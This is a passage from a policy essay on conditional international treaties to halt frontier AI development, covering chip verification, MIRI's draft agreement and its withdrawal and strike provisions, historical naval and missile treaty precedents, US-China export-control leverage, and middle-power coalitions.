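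Other researchers are working on checks from outside the chip. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) concerns whether the electric current a chip draws can confirm what its owner says it is doing. The data it cites include recordings of Nvidia chips doing secret training while supposedly serving users. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a way to record all the data entering and leaving a cluster. The method needs no processor that both sides trust, so it would avoid a dispute over who makes the recording device. It supplies only raw evidence, which inspectors would still have to interpret.

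Governments could test some verification tools before they negotiate anything. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) suggests trying them on American chip exports. Officials could ask a foreign buyer at short notice to return particular chips, which a smuggler could not do. They could also measure how quickly a chip answers a signal from a trusted server. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a chip whose reply arrives within 10 milliseconds of the signal being sent is at most 1,000 kilometres away. But Chinese buyers might see such checks as part of the export controls and trust them less in a treaty.

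How soon these tools arrive may decide how long a pause can last. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models two rivals who pause while the world's computing power keeps growing. This growth lets a country that secretly resumes catch up with the frozen frontier faster, which leaves the other less time to respond. Cooperation holds only while the monitoring needed to deter cheating costs each country no more than it gains from the pause. In Gan's example, monitoring begins to cost more than that after 18.9 months. The limit rises to 25.5 months if both sides do matched safety research that each can verify, and to 31.8 if monitoring costs half as much.

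These figures depend on Gan's assumptions, but all three are shorter than even the faster estimate for new chips with built-in controls, which is five and a half years. A pause that began now would have to rely at first on inspectors inside data centres and on limits to how many new chips anyone could make, both of which MIRI's agreement would allow.

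## Inducing rival states to join

A membership trigger that names China achieves nothing if China prefers to stay out. In the earlier example, mutual restraint was worth 3 to a state and racing was worth 4w, where w is the state's own estimate of its chance of winning. A state that puts w at 0.9 expects 3.6 from racing and will not sign. Other governments can give members a benefit b, impose a penalty s on states that stay out, or lower w by withholding the chips that the holdout needs to win. The state joins if 3 + b is greater than 4w − s, so when w is 0.9, b and s must total more than 0.6. If withholding chips lowers w to 0.7, racing is worth 2.8 and the state joins without a benefit or penalty.

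MIRI's November 2025 agreement combines all of these. But its rules on outsiders can apply only once the United States and China have both joined, so they can induce only other states to join. To bring in China, the United States must rely on what it and its allies can offer or withhold without a treaty.

### Supervised chips for members

Under Article I of the agreement, only members may own or run AI chips and chip factories that could lead to superintelligence if unsupervised. The treaty in If Anyone Builds It has the same rule. Scher and colleagues say states have a reason to join because members can make and hold chips "without a protective response from other states", so part of the benefit is not being attacked.

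Members could also buy AI chips and chip-making equipment from one another. The agreement's technical staff would normally approve chip sales, but equipment sales would need the consent of both the United States and China. A chip is useful for only a few years, but a factory can supply chips for many, so without this requirement a state could join, build up a chip industry and then leave.

The MIRI Technical Governance Team, which wrote the agreement, suggests further benefits of joining in a post about non-members. States that join could use the coalition's computing clusters for socially beneficial work, and richer members would give poorer ones technical help and share their costs. The United States and China would do much of the monitoring in the early years, when it costs most, which would make joining cheaper for small countries later. The lower cost also gives those countries a reason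 to wait, so negotiators might want to reserve some benefits for states that join early.

These benefits would attract only states that want supervised chips and cannot get unsupervised ones, as is true of most countries that import all their AI hardware. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes a Secure Chips Agreement that relies on the same incentive and is modelled on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Since few countries make the most advanced chips, only a small group would have to take an active part. According to the paper, large importers such as Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates would probably resent the agreement, and might see an unfair divide between states that are allowed to have the technology and states that are not.

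### Withholding chips from everyone else

Under MIRI's agreement, members would generally refuse to sell non-members AI chips or the equipment for making them. They would also need permission to sell non-members any other chip made with a process of 28 nanometres or finer. This includes the processors in ordinary phones and laptops, so a non-member's electronics industry would depend on the coalition's approval.

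Denying AI chips to states that refuse to join could work because so few companies make them. Nvidia designs most AI chips, and the Taiwanese company TSMC makes about 90 per cent of the most advanced processors used in them. Only the Dutch firm ASML sells the machines that print the finest circuits, and three companies dominate the market for the memory the chips need. The MIRI team thinks that if China, the United States and their close allies all joined, no country outside the agreement could realistically produce state-of-the-art AI hardware.

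Taiwan would have to take part, but China would not accept it as a member state. Scher and colleagues suggest copying Taiwan's arrangement under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Taiwan is not a party to that treaty but says it considers itself bound by it, and it admits inspectors under an agreement with the United States and the International Atomic Energy Agency. Without a similar arrangement, the coalition would be refusing equipment to Taiwan, which makes most of the coalition's chips.

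A holdout would keep the chips it already had. The MIRI team expects this stock to shrink as chips fail and become obsolete, but better algorithms could more than make up for this. A holdout that started with 10,000 chips and lost a quarter of its remaining chips each year would have about 4,200 after three years. If the compute needed for a given capability kept falling to a third of its previous level each year, those 4,200 chips could do what 114,000 could have done at the start. Algorithms would probably improve more slowly once the leading countries had restricted research, and the team thinks a country short of compute would need many years to cancel out the coalition's advantage.

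The agreement also forbids members' citizens and companies to fund, host, teach or equip banned research anywhere in the world, partly because even a few leading researchers moving to a holdout could speed up its programme considerably.

### Sanctions, sabotage and strikes

For states that still refuse, Scher and colleagues at MIRI list bans on importing those states' AI services, economic sanctions and visa bans. They cite North Korea and Iran as examples of how governments can treat such countries. North Korea, however, left the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and built nuclear weapons despite severe sanctions, and they admit that the penalties were not enough. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined the treaty and also acquired nuclear weapons. Many people still consider the treaty a success because they expected far more countries to acquire them. By MIRI's reasoning, an AI treaty could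 not tolerate even one such exception, because a single country that builds superintelligence could kill everyone.

Article XII therefore goes further by letting any member take "protective actions" if credible evidence shows that someone, in a member state or elsewhere, is developing superintelligence in violation of the limits or is about to. These actions include hacking to sabotage a project, seizing chips, and military strikes on AI hardware. Unless time is short, the member must first try measures such as sanctions and an appeal to the UN Security Council. Its action must be necessary and proportionate, and the member may not use the threat as a pretext to take territory or change a government. It must publish its reasons and the conditions under which it will stop. Other members promise not to retaliate.

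Most treaties leave such threats unstated. Scher and colleagues wrote theirs down because they consider deterrence essential to the agreement and think it works better when everyone knows what will happen. A written rule can also limit abuse by defining when force is unacceptable. They want strikes to remain a last resort, but say the threat is necessary because some leaders may wrongly believe that a recklessly built superintelligence would benefit them.

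#### Would it be legal?

The article appeals to the right of self-defence in Article 51 of the UN Charter. That right applies "if an armed attack occurs", and many lawyers extend it to an attack that is about to happen, but a training run is neither. When Israel bombed an Iraqi nuclear reactor in 1981 and called it self-defence, the Security Council unanimously condemned the attack as a violation of the Charter.

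MIRI's definitions make the problem worse. The agreement treats any unauthorised development above its limits as aimed at superintelligence. If a company in a non-member state repeated the training of DeepSeek-V3, its data centre could become a target, even though Scher and colleagues do not consider that training dangerous with 2025 methods.

Members might accept this risk by signing, although the UN Charter takes precedence over any treaty that conflicts with it. Non-members have not consented to the treaty, so it cannot impose duties on them. Scher and colleagues cite the Stuxnet computer worm, which destroyed Iranian centrifuges in 2010, and the Israeli and American air strikes on Iran in June 2025. These precedents show that governments are willing to use force in this way, but not that it is legal.

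The Security Council could make an attack lawful by authorising it. If the United States and China both supported the agreement, they would need to persuade Russia, Britain and France not to veto the authorisation, and win enough votes from the other members. This would be slow, but more than one government would have to agree before going to war.

#### Would it start a war?

Article XII acknowledges that protective actions are escalatory. A member can decide on its own that the evidence is credible and attack. The agreement's council reviews the action only afterwards, and the United States or China could veto a finding against itself. The promise not to retaliate binds only members, so a nuclear-armed holdout would remain free to retaliate.

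The threat of air strikes also gives a holdout reason to bury its data centres or spread them out, which makes them harder to monitor. The threat may also make the holdout hurry. The MIRI team recognises that a state may dash for superintelligence if it thinks it can finish before others stop it.

Scher and colleagues would answer that a superintelligence is more dangerous than a limited strike. That argument persuades only people who already share their view of the danger, and a government that shared it would probably have joined. The leaders of a holdout state would see a strike on a commercial data centre as ordinary aggression. Article XII may be credible against a small state without nuclear weapons, but it offers very little help with China.

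### Trading chips for a slowdown

Simon Goldstein, a philosopher, and Peter Salib, a law professor, propose economic pressure on China instead. In October 2026, after several AI company leaders had called for a slower pace, they argued in *How to Make an AI Deal With China* that China will never accept a deal that leaves it permanently in second place. They concluded that the United States must be ready to threaten "throttling", or restricting trade to hold back China's AI development, to encourage a deal that slows both countries. Their subtitle, "Trade Throttling for Pacing", suggests that Washington would give up the restrictions if Beijing agreed to slow down.

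This is a harder line than they took in 2025. That March, *DeepSeek Points Toward U.S.-China Cooperation, Not a Race* called collaboration the rational American response to China's advances. In April, *The Case for a Joint U.S.-China AI Lab* proposed that the two countries jointly back one laboratory.

The terms of a deal may matter more than the pressure to accept it. Suppose an equal deal is worth 3 to China and one that freezes the American lead is worth 1.5. If China thinks it has an even chance of winning, racing is worth 2. It would then refuse the unequal deal but accept the equal one without being threatened.

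The threat becomes useful if China hopes the United States will slow down anyway. China could then keep going and get the payoff of 4 for racing while its rival holds back. If Washington can throttle China's progress, that plan becomes less attractive, and the United States can offer to slow down at less risk. *Recursive Self-Denial*, a December 2026 report by the American research firm Rhodium Group, describes a similar view among Anthropic and others who favour strict controls. They think the United States can risk slowing its own development only if China slows in parallel.

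#### How much China still needs American chips

The United States has restricted sales of advanced chips to China since October 2022, and in 2026 China was still far from replacing them with its own. Feith, writing for the Hudson Institute, an American think tank, reports that Nvidia's leading chips are five to eight times as powerful as Huawei's best. He cites an estimate that in 2026 the United States will produce the equivalent of 6.89 million Nvidia B300s, and Huawei the equivalent of 62,000 to 160,000, about 1 to 2 per cent as much.

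Chinese companies could partly avoid the restrictions by renting American chips in other countries. The controls relied on officials being able to prevent this but, as *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* points out, did not themselves give officials the means to do so. In November 2026 the US Commerce Department's export control office, BIS (2026), issued a rule to close this gap. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), exporters now need a licence to supply advanced chips to data centres that provide "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters in China. They also need one for most shipments of such chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, because officials fear that buyers there will pass the chips on.

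Rhodium Group compared strictly enforcing these controls with letting Chinese companies rent computing power through big American cloud providers. Under strict enforcement, the United States would have 12 times as much computing power installed in 2027 as Chinese companies could use, compared with six times if renting were allowed. By 2030 the ratio would depend heavily on China's own factories.

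| China's chip production by 2030 | Ratio if China can rent from American providers | Ratio under strict controls |
|---|---|---|
| Grows slowly | 5 | 17 |
| Grows quickly | 3 | 5 |

The American threat is therefore strong now but may weaken. If China's factories do well, strict controls would leave it no further behind in 2030 than loose controls would if its factories did badly. A Chinese government that expected this could wait rather than join.

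Even a large gap in compute would only delay China. If algorithms keep improving at the usually estimated rate, a country with a seventeenth of its rival's compute would need about two and a half years to match what the rival can do today. With a fifth, it would need about a year and a half. These figures are rough, since the rate may not hold for a country with so little compute for experiments, but they give some idea of how long negotiators would have.

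#### What China can withhold in return

China can also restrict supplies. In *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy*, Goujon, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) rate the United States and its allies as dominant in semiconductors and cloud computing, and China as dominant in critical raw materials and connected devices. The raw materials include rare earths, metals that manufacturers need for magnets, motors and electronics.

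China used this power in 2025. *Reining in the Export Control Arms Race*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, recounts that China first required licences for some rare earths during a dispute over American tariffs. In May, after the US Commerce Department issued guidance on Huawei's AI chips, China stopped all rare earth exports, to every country. The United States responded with controls on chip-design software and on ethane, which China uses to make plastics.

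Washington then relaxed its chip controls. In August it let Nvidia and AMD resume some sales to China in return for 15 per cent of the revenue, and in December it approved sales of the more powerful H200 (Bauerle Danzman, *A Strategy of Extraction*, 2026). The National Interest's *Washington's Willingness to Sell New Chips Shows China's Growing Strength* (2025) attributes the change to fear of trade disruption. Money was clearly a motive too. A Chinese official would have learned that China can get American chip threats softened without offering anything on AI safety.

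The November 2026 rule is evidence on the other side, because Washington tightened its controls even though China could cut off rare earths again. But Rhodium Group still expects fear of retaliation to keep the United States from fully committing to strict enforcement. Sinica Podcast's *The China Chokepoints Nobody's Watching* describes rare earths as the cheapest of China's many weapons, with more lasting ones among hundreds of little-noticed industrial goods.

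A threat to restrict only chips would be easier to believe than a threat to restrict trade in general, because it would cost the United States much less to carry out. McFaul (2026), in *How To Manage Tech Competition with China*, estimates that a sharp break with the Chinese economy would cost American business more than $1 trillion in sales over ten years.

### Why pressure can make a treaty look like containment

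China also has to believe that the restrictions would end if it agreed to slow down. It has little reason to so far, because the United States introduced its chip controls without offering to lift them in return for a treaty. CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* describes the aim of the controls as pushing China back while the United States races ahead to human-level AI. BIS justifies the November rule as a way to stop companies from getting around existing restrictions, and does not mention a slowdown.

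Chinese suspicion of safety talks is easy to understand. *The Art of (Not) Making an AI Safety Deal With China* (Thorbecke, September 2026) reports that a social media account linked to China's state broadcaster warned that such talks could become another attempt to contain the country. *Trump Has the Cards for an AI Deal With China*, a May opinion piece in Townhall, describes a similar response at a meeting in Beijing. When the writer remarked that the United States and the Soviet Union had needed more than a decade after the Cuban Missile Crisis to build towards nuclear coordination, a counterpart replied, "That did not end well for the Soviet Union."

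Throttling could also create the race it is supposed to stop. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) finds that China does not publicly appear to be trying to beat the United States to superintelligence. If so, harsher controls might convince Chinese leaders that superintelligence is worth racing for. They have already tried to reduce the country's dependence on American chips. In 2025 China's internet regulator told companies not to buy from Nvidia, according to ChinaFile's *Chips and Soybeans*. As China gives up American chips by choice, the United States can gain less by offering or withholding them.

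MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, want the two governments to exchange technical advice on shared risks without discussing export controls. This would protect modest talks from the trade dispute. Export controls are harder to exclude from negotiations over a halt, because limits on training and controls on chips both determine how much AI each country can build. *US-China trade talks should pave way for AI safety treaty*, the 2025 article that restates the Conditional AI Safety Treaty, instead proposes replacing the American controls with joint supervision of computing power on equal terms.

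MIRI's agreement gives China only a partial incentive to join. Once China joined, it could normally buy American chips, but the United States could still veto any sale of chipmaking equipment. China might see this as being kept permanently in second place, which Goldstein and Salib say it will not accept.

A more believable offer would lift the restrictions in stages. The United States could release a batch of chips each time inspectors cleared a group of Chinese data centres. China would then gain something at every step and would not have to rely on an American promise about later years. American officials would object that China would keep the chips if the deal collapsed. They would probably rather rent China computing power in data centres abroad because they could cut it off within hours, which is also why China would want to own the chips.

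## Leaving or suspending the treaty when a rival does not comply

A membership trigger protects a state only until its rival joins, so a treaty also needs an exit clause, under which the state's duty to hold back lasts only while its rival keeps to the limits. If a deal on AI collapsed, the American government would want to know how quickly it could let its own companies resume the restricted work.

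Suppose the United States and China have both banned training above 10²⁴ FLOP, and American spies find a secret Chinese run above that limit. If the treaty has an escalator clause, the United States may exceed the limit by as much as China has, but must keep to all its other duties. The United States might instead suspend the treaty, which would free it from some or all of its duties until China complied again, or it might withdraw entirely.

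Article 60 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties allows suspension after a "material breach", even if the treaty itself doesn't mention it. A material breach occurs when a state repudiates the treaty or violates a provision essential to its purpose. In a treaty between two states, the injured state may then suspend or end all or part of it. In a larger treaty, one member can suspend its own duties without the others' consent if the breach radically changes every member's position. Lawyers usually give disarmament as the example, and a secret superintelligence project would fit too. The suspending state normally has to give the others three months to object, but it can act sooner in cases of "special urgency".

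Article 60 applies only when a member breaks the treaty. If a company in a country outside the treaty trains a very large model, no member has broken the treaty, so the members need an escalator or withdrawal clause. Many arms control treaties let a member withdraw if it decides that "extraordinary events" related to the treaty's subject have jeopardised its "supreme interests". The member judges this for itself and does not have to prove that anyone cheated.

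### Battleships and the escalator clause

The London Naval Treaty of 1930 limited the cruisers, destroyers and submarines of the United States, Britain and Japan, but France and Italy did not accept these limits. Article 21 therefore let any of the three build more if new ships of a country not bound by them materially affected its security. The country building more had to tell the other two how much tonnage it would add and why, but did not have to wait. The other two could then make a proportionate increase in the same category of ship. All three used the treaty's exceptions in 1936 to keep tonnage above their limits, according to the U.S. State Department's *Retention of naval tonnage*.

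American officials never settled what counted as a matching increase. The Secretary of the Navy thought that if Britain added light cruisers, the United States could answer with heavy ones. A leading admiral and a senator who had helped negotiate the treaty disagreed. An AI treaty would raise similar questions. If China secretly ran thousands of copies of a model to do AI research, it would be unclear how large a training run the United States could start in response.

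The United States, Britain and France agreed a treaty in 1936 that Japan refused to join. It limited battleships to 35,000 tons and their guns to 14 inches, but the gun limit would rise to 16 inches if Japan or Italy had not accepted it by April 1937. Japan did not, so the higher limit applied. The tonnage limit had no such automatic rise, as the naval history site Navy General Board notes. Under Article 25, reprinted in NavWeaps' *Treaty for the Limitation of Naval Armament*, a member could exceed the tonnage limit if an outside power authorised, built or acquired an oversized ship. The member had to announce what it intended and why, then consult the others for three months.

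In February 1938 the three governments asked Japan to assure them that it was not building battleships above 35,000 tons. A Japanese Admiralty official called such an assurance "a step back toward the yoke of the ratio system", according to the New Zealand Herald's *Strong Cruisers* (1938). The ratio system came from earlier treaties that had allowed Japan a smaller fleet than Britain or the United States.

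The Americans wanted to use the escalator clause but lacked proof. In a March telegram that President Roosevelt approved, Secretary of State Hull (1938) admitted there was "no completely convincing evidence" of an oversized ship. Hull relied instead on Japan's refusal to give information.

Hull also wanted no upper limit on the size of American ships. According to *Strength of Navies*, a newspaper report from that April, the United States warned that after three months it would build without limits unless the members agreed on a new limit or were assured that they had no reason to exceed the old one. On 30 June the three governments agreed on a limit of 45,000 tons. Britain's naval minister told Parliament that this was higher than Britain wanted but the lowest figure they could agree on, and that Britain would stay at 40,000 tons for the time being, the Evening Post reported in *Britain,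 France, U.S.A.* (1938). Germany signed a matching protocol with Britain the same day.

Hull's suspicion was correct. Japan had begun building the battleship Yamato, of about 64,000 tons, in November 1937, so even the new limit was far too low to match it. The clause did let the members raise one limit without abandoning the others, and in their consultations they agreed on a ceiling that the United States had not wanted at first.

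An escalator clause in an AI treaty could work similarly. If China had trained a model with 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, American companies could go up to that level but no further, and inspections would continue in both countries. The treaty could also make a refusal to admit inspectors sufficient grounds for invoking the clause, so that nobody would have to stretch the text as Hull did. But the size of a secret training run may be as hard to discover as the Yamato's tonnage was. Matching a rival is also more dangerous with AI than with ships. The balance between two navies may stay the same when both build bigger ships, but each stronger model would bring both countries closer to a superintelligence that neither can control.

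### The end of the INF treaty

The 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. It had no end date, but a supreme-interests clause let either side leave with six months' notice. An American president can invoke this clause without consulting Congress, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Withdrawal from the INF Treaty*.

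According to an article in The Moscow Times (2019), the United States accused Russia of secretly developing a banned missile, the 9M729, from the mid-2000s and testing it at ranges well over 500 kilometres. Russia denied this. President Trump also pointed out that the treaty did not bind China.

On 2 February 2019 the United States gave notice that it would withdraw from the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty. It suspended its own obligations the same day, and Russia immediately did the same. The notice period therefore delayed the treaty's legal end without prolonging compliance, though it left six months for negotiation. The Moscow Times (2019) reported when the decision was announced that Secretary of State Mike Pompeo said the United States would reconsider if Russia complied. Russia did not, and the treaty ended on 2 August. Sixteen days later the United States tested a missile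 that the treaty would have prohibited.

President Putin then made a conditional commitment of his own, promising not to deploy such missiles in "any given region" until American ones were deployed there, according to Arms Control Today's *Russia Cancels Intermediate-Range Missile Moratorium*. NATO did not believe the promise because, it said, Russia had already deployed the 9M729. In November 2024 Russia fired a new intermediate-range missile at Ukraine.

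Russia ended its missile moratorium without notice on 4 August 2025. Its foreign ministry said that events were "developing towards the actual deployment" of American missiles in Europe and Asia, in a statement quoted in The Kyiv Independent's *Russia abandons moratorium on deployment of short intermediate range missiles*. Russia had originally promised to keep the moratorium in each region until American missiles arrived there. Instead, it ended the moratorium everywhere at once, partly because of deployments it expected. No treaty body existed to decide whether Russia's condition had been met, so Russia decided for itself.

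### Russia's reversals in 2023

Russia withdrew its ratification of the nuclear test-ban treaty in November 2023, when the treaty still lacked other ratifications it needed to take effect. Russia had ratified in 2000, and Putin said it should now mirror the United States, which had signed but never ratified. Russia only had to pass a law to withdraw its ratification, whereas leaving the treaty once it was in force would have required citing its supreme interests and giving six months' notice. Russia remained a signatory, kept its monitoring stations running and said it would test only if the United States did. The monitoring network has not detected a Russian test since.

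If the United States ratified an AI treaty first and China had still not joined years later, the United States could probably withdraw its ratification. That could reassure a government that is nervous about ratifying first. But other countries could withdraw too, so a treaty that was slowly gaining the ratifications it needed to take effect could start losing them.

New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, allowed each country 1,550 deployed warheads. Either could withdraw with three months' notice, but the treaty had no clause on suspension. Putin announced a suspension anyway in February 2023, and it took effect within days. He mainly cited American support for Ukraine, including alleged help with attacks on Russian bomber bases. The United States called the suspension legally invalid and later withheld its own data in response.

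Russia said it would keep to the warhead limit but stopped exchanging data and refused inspections, which had been on hold since the pandemic. The US State Department then said it could not determine whether Russia was complying. In September 2025 Putin offered to observe the limits for another year if the United States did too, but the two countries had not agreed to this when the treaty expired on 5 February 2026.

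A similar suspension would do more damage to an AI treaty. Countries can count each other's missile silos by satellite without permission, but they cannot count training runs that way. If China stopped admitting inspectors but promised to keep to the training limit, the United States would have little more than that promise to rely on. A dispute over Taiwan could cause such a suspension even if both countries had obeyed the AI limits. Negotiators could reduce the danger by stating in the treaty that refusing inspections is itself a serious breach, whatever the reason.

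### MIRI's Article XV

Both MIRI texts end with a nearly identical Article XV on withdrawal. A member may leave under a supreme-interests clause with 12 months' notice. During that year, it must help inspectors ensure that it cannot develop, train or run dangerous AI after it leaves. It must move its advanced chipmaking equipment and all its chip clusters above 16 H100s to approved control abroad, or permanently disable them. After leaving, it would still face protective actions if it tried to build superintelligence.

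The supreme-interests wording and long notice come from older treaties. A state can leave the Chemical Weapons Convention with 90 days' notice and the Outer Space Treaty with a year's. Scher and colleagues admit that the duty to give up equipment goes further than any earlier withdrawal clause they could readily find.

They want these barriers because one country's departure to race for superintelligence might lead others to follow. They also cite North Korea's departure from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. North Korea gave notice of withdrawal in 1993, then suspended it one day before the withdrawal took effect. When it left in January 2003, it claimed that only that one day remained, so the other members got almost none of the three months' warning they expected. Under Article XV of the proposed treaty, a state that did the same would in theory have no large chip clusters left by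 the time it was free to use them.

Barriers to leaving also help a treaty survive mistakes. Suppose the United States and China each have a 5 per cent chance every year of wrongly concluding that the other has cheated, and either would leave at once if it thought so. The chance that the treaty lasts ten years is then (0.95 × 0.95)¹⁰, or about 36 per cent, and the halt MIRI proposes might need to last for decades.

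#### Leaving because the other side cheated

Article XV treats a state that leaves because its rival cheated the same as one that leaves in order to race. If American officials found signs of a secret Chinese cluster, the agreement's rules on disputes would require China to acknowledge the complaint within 36 hours and explain itself within five days. If the explanation was unconvincing, the United States could take the matter to the two-member council, but China could veto a finding against itself. The United States could then withdraw, but it would have to disable its own clusters while China kept the secret one.

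The earlier payoffs (3 for mutual restraint, 1 for an open race and 0 for holding back alone) give a rough idea of how much this matters. Let k be the chance that China cheats and d the chance that the United States notices the cheating in time. If the United States can resume training when it notices, joining is worth 3(1 − k) + kd. If it has to give up its chips to leave, noticing gains it nothing, and joining is worth only 3(1 − k).

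With d at 90 per cent, a government that could resume would join even if it put the chance of Chinese cheating at 95 per cent. Under Article XV, it would join only if it put that chance below two thirds, the same threshold as in the earlier example where nobody noticed the cheating. The barrier would therefore deter the suspicious governments that conditional treaties are meant to attract. It might appeal to a government that worried more about its rival leaving openly to race than about secret cheating, since the rival would have to give up its chips too.

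In practice, the United States probably wouldn't use Article XV. Neither MIRI text excludes the general right to suspend a treaty after a material breach, so American officials could suspend the agreement, as they did the INF treaty, then keep the chips and resume training. Scher and colleagues accept that no agreement can stop a state from taking actions it considers necessary for its security. It is also hard to imagine anyone forcing the United States or China to disable its data centres. Article XV would be much more effective against a smaller country that depended on the coalition for its chips.

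Scher and colleagues mention stronger mechanisms that negotiators could add. American and Chinese officials could install "killswitches" that can permanently turn off each other's clusters. New chips could need regular approval from several countries to keep working. Or members could put important data centres in third countries, which could seize or destroy them if the owner withdrew.

Killswitches that let each state turn off the other's declared clusters would be harder for a powerful state to ignore, but they would also give a successful cheat more power. A hidden Chinese cluster, for example, would have no American killswitch, so China could turn off the declared American clusters and keep running its own. An honest government would therefore probably accept such a device only if it was confident that inspectors had found almost every chip. Placing data centres in a third country would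 limit what either rival could do to the other, but it would give the host country a great deal of leverage over both.

### Notice periods and the speed of AI

The Yamato took about four years to build, so three months of consultation in 1938 was a short delay, but twelve months is a long time in AI. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues at the independent AI testing organisation METR estimate in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) that AI time horizons double about every 3.6 months. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. The best public models now reach about 27 hours on tasks that are mostly in software.

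If the trend continues, horizons will grow by a factor of 2^(t/3.6) in t months. The table compares this growth with how much a hidden cluster of 10,000 H100s could compute in the same time, using MIRI's estimate that such a cluster takes 1.2 days to perform 10²⁴ FLOP.

| Delay | Where it appears | Growth in time horizons | Computing by the hidden cluster, as a multiple of 10²⁴ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
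| 5 days | MIRI's deadline for explaining a suspected violation | 3% | 4 |
| 3 months | 1936 naval treaty, New START | 1.8-fold | 75 |
| 6 months | INF treaty | 3.2-fold | 150 |
| 12 months | MIRI's Article XV | 10-fold | 300 |

In twelve months, a horizon of 27 hours would grow to about 270 hours, or nearly seven working weeks. An honest state that observed a one-year notice period while its rival raced could fall behind by that much, on top of any lead the rival had gained in secret.

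The trend held up fairly well in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026). Allowing for uncertainty about how long people need for each task changed the doubling time by less than 10 per cent, although it could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. If the same 10 per cent margin applies to the newest estimate of the doubling time, time horizons would grow between 8-fold and 13-fold in a year.

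The significance of a tenfold increase in AI time horizons is less clear. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) analysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that going from 3-minute tasks to 30-minute tasks was much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to five hours. Above half an hour, each doubling of the time a task takes people added a fairly steady amount of difficulty, so another tenfold increase would probably be a large advance.

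In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) objects that benchmarks overstate what AI can do in real research. Naam calculates that, for tasks that models complete 80 per cent of the time, horizons inferred from METR's measurements are 33 times as long as those in OpenAI's internal data and 41 times as long as those in Google's. OpenAI's internal horizon also grew more slowly between June and October than the METR trend predicts. If Naam is right, a year's notice would set an honest state back less than the table suggests.

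The METR trend also comes from companies racing with few limits on their chips or research. A secret project under a treaty would have fewer chips and less research to draw on, so it would probably advance more slowly. However, it could start from the powerful older models that both MIRI texts allow companies to keep, and repeat advances that others had already made.

A long notice period is still useful when the state that gives notice wants to race, because that state remains bound for the whole period and the others have time to negotiate or prepare. But the same rule delays a state that wants to protect itself from a cheat. Negotiators could keep MIRI's 12 months for ordinary withdrawal and add a much faster right to suspend, for example if a member refused a challenge inspection or failed to explain a suspected violation within the five days. To limit the damage from a false alarm, the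 treaty could require the suspending state to keep admitting inspectors and to train only up to the level it believed its rival had reached. Both countries could then return to the old limit if the suspicion turned out to be wrong, though they could not undo any AI progress made in the meantime.

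## Smaller coalitions that act before the United States and China

A country such as Norway or Kenya has almost no chance of winning a race to superintelligence, so it has little to lose from a halt and can sign a treaty before the United States or China does. It also gains from any treaty that slows the leaders. But because it isn't one of them, its signature alone slows nobody. People who want middle powers to go first therefore ask them to do more than sign. These states could write the treaty and build its institutions, or threaten to withhold chips, equipment, researchers and access to their markets. They could also publicly promise to accept limits as soon as the great powers do.

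Middle powers' other options look poor. *Modeling the geopolitics of AI development* concludes that they have little chance of winning a race to superintelligence and cannot make a superpower stop by acting alone. That leaves what the paper calls a "Vassal's Wager", which means allying with one superpower and hoping that it wins. The wager succeeds only if the ally builds superintelligence first, keeps control of it, avoids a devastating war and then respects its partner's sovereignty. To take invented figures, if the chances of these were 50, 70, 80 and 60 per cent, each assuming the earlier ones had come true, the wager would succeed about 17 per cent of the time.

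### Writing the rules first

A small country can start a treaty it has no power to enforce. Ireland proposed a ban on the spread of nuclear weapons at the UN in 1958, and in 1961 the General Assembly unanimously adopted an Irish resolution calling for one. The United States and the Soviet Union wrote most of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, but only after both decided they wanted it. NUS Asia Research Institute's *Who will save the world from a US-China AI arms race?* gives a similar task to Canada, Australia and countries in Europe and Asia, on the grounds that the two AI superpowers have put their own interests ahead of cooperation on safety.

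In September 2026 some of these countries began to act. *The Group Chat Where World Leaders Are Racing to Create AI Controls* (Zeff, Hinshaw and Parkinson, 2026) reports that when Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, texted Canada's Mark Carney about a plan to regulate AI, Carney answered within ten minutes, "Of course. We're in." On 21 September leaders and ministers of 20 countries and the president of the European Commission issued *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), published by the President of the Republic of Finland. They asked companies to test models before release and give independent evaluators enough access, and governments to share reports of serious incidents. They also asked UN members to "explore creating" an institution that could set standards, enable verification and "convene states when capability thresholds are crossed".

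That last phrase resembles a risk trigger, but crossing a threshold would lead to a meeting instead of a halt. The leaders named no thresholds and did not say what states should do after meeting. Neither the United States nor China signed, and Le Monde Informatique's *Appel à renforcer le contrôle de l'IA* ("Call to strengthen control of AI") also lists Britain, France, Japan, India and South Korea among those absent at launch.

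A treaty banning superintelligence would be harder to draft than it looks, partly because the American government now uses the word more broadly. Bello (2026), in *Canada and Europe Need a Way to See the AI*, points out that an American executive order of 29 September uses "Super Intelligence" for everything that people already call AI. Under that usage, the word no longer distinguishes more capable systems from existing ones, so the treaty would need its own definition. Bello also notes that the most capable models are often unreleased, and wants Canada and the European Union to demand information about them together. Without that information, an institution monitoring thresholds would learn that a model had crossed one only after the company chose to announce it.

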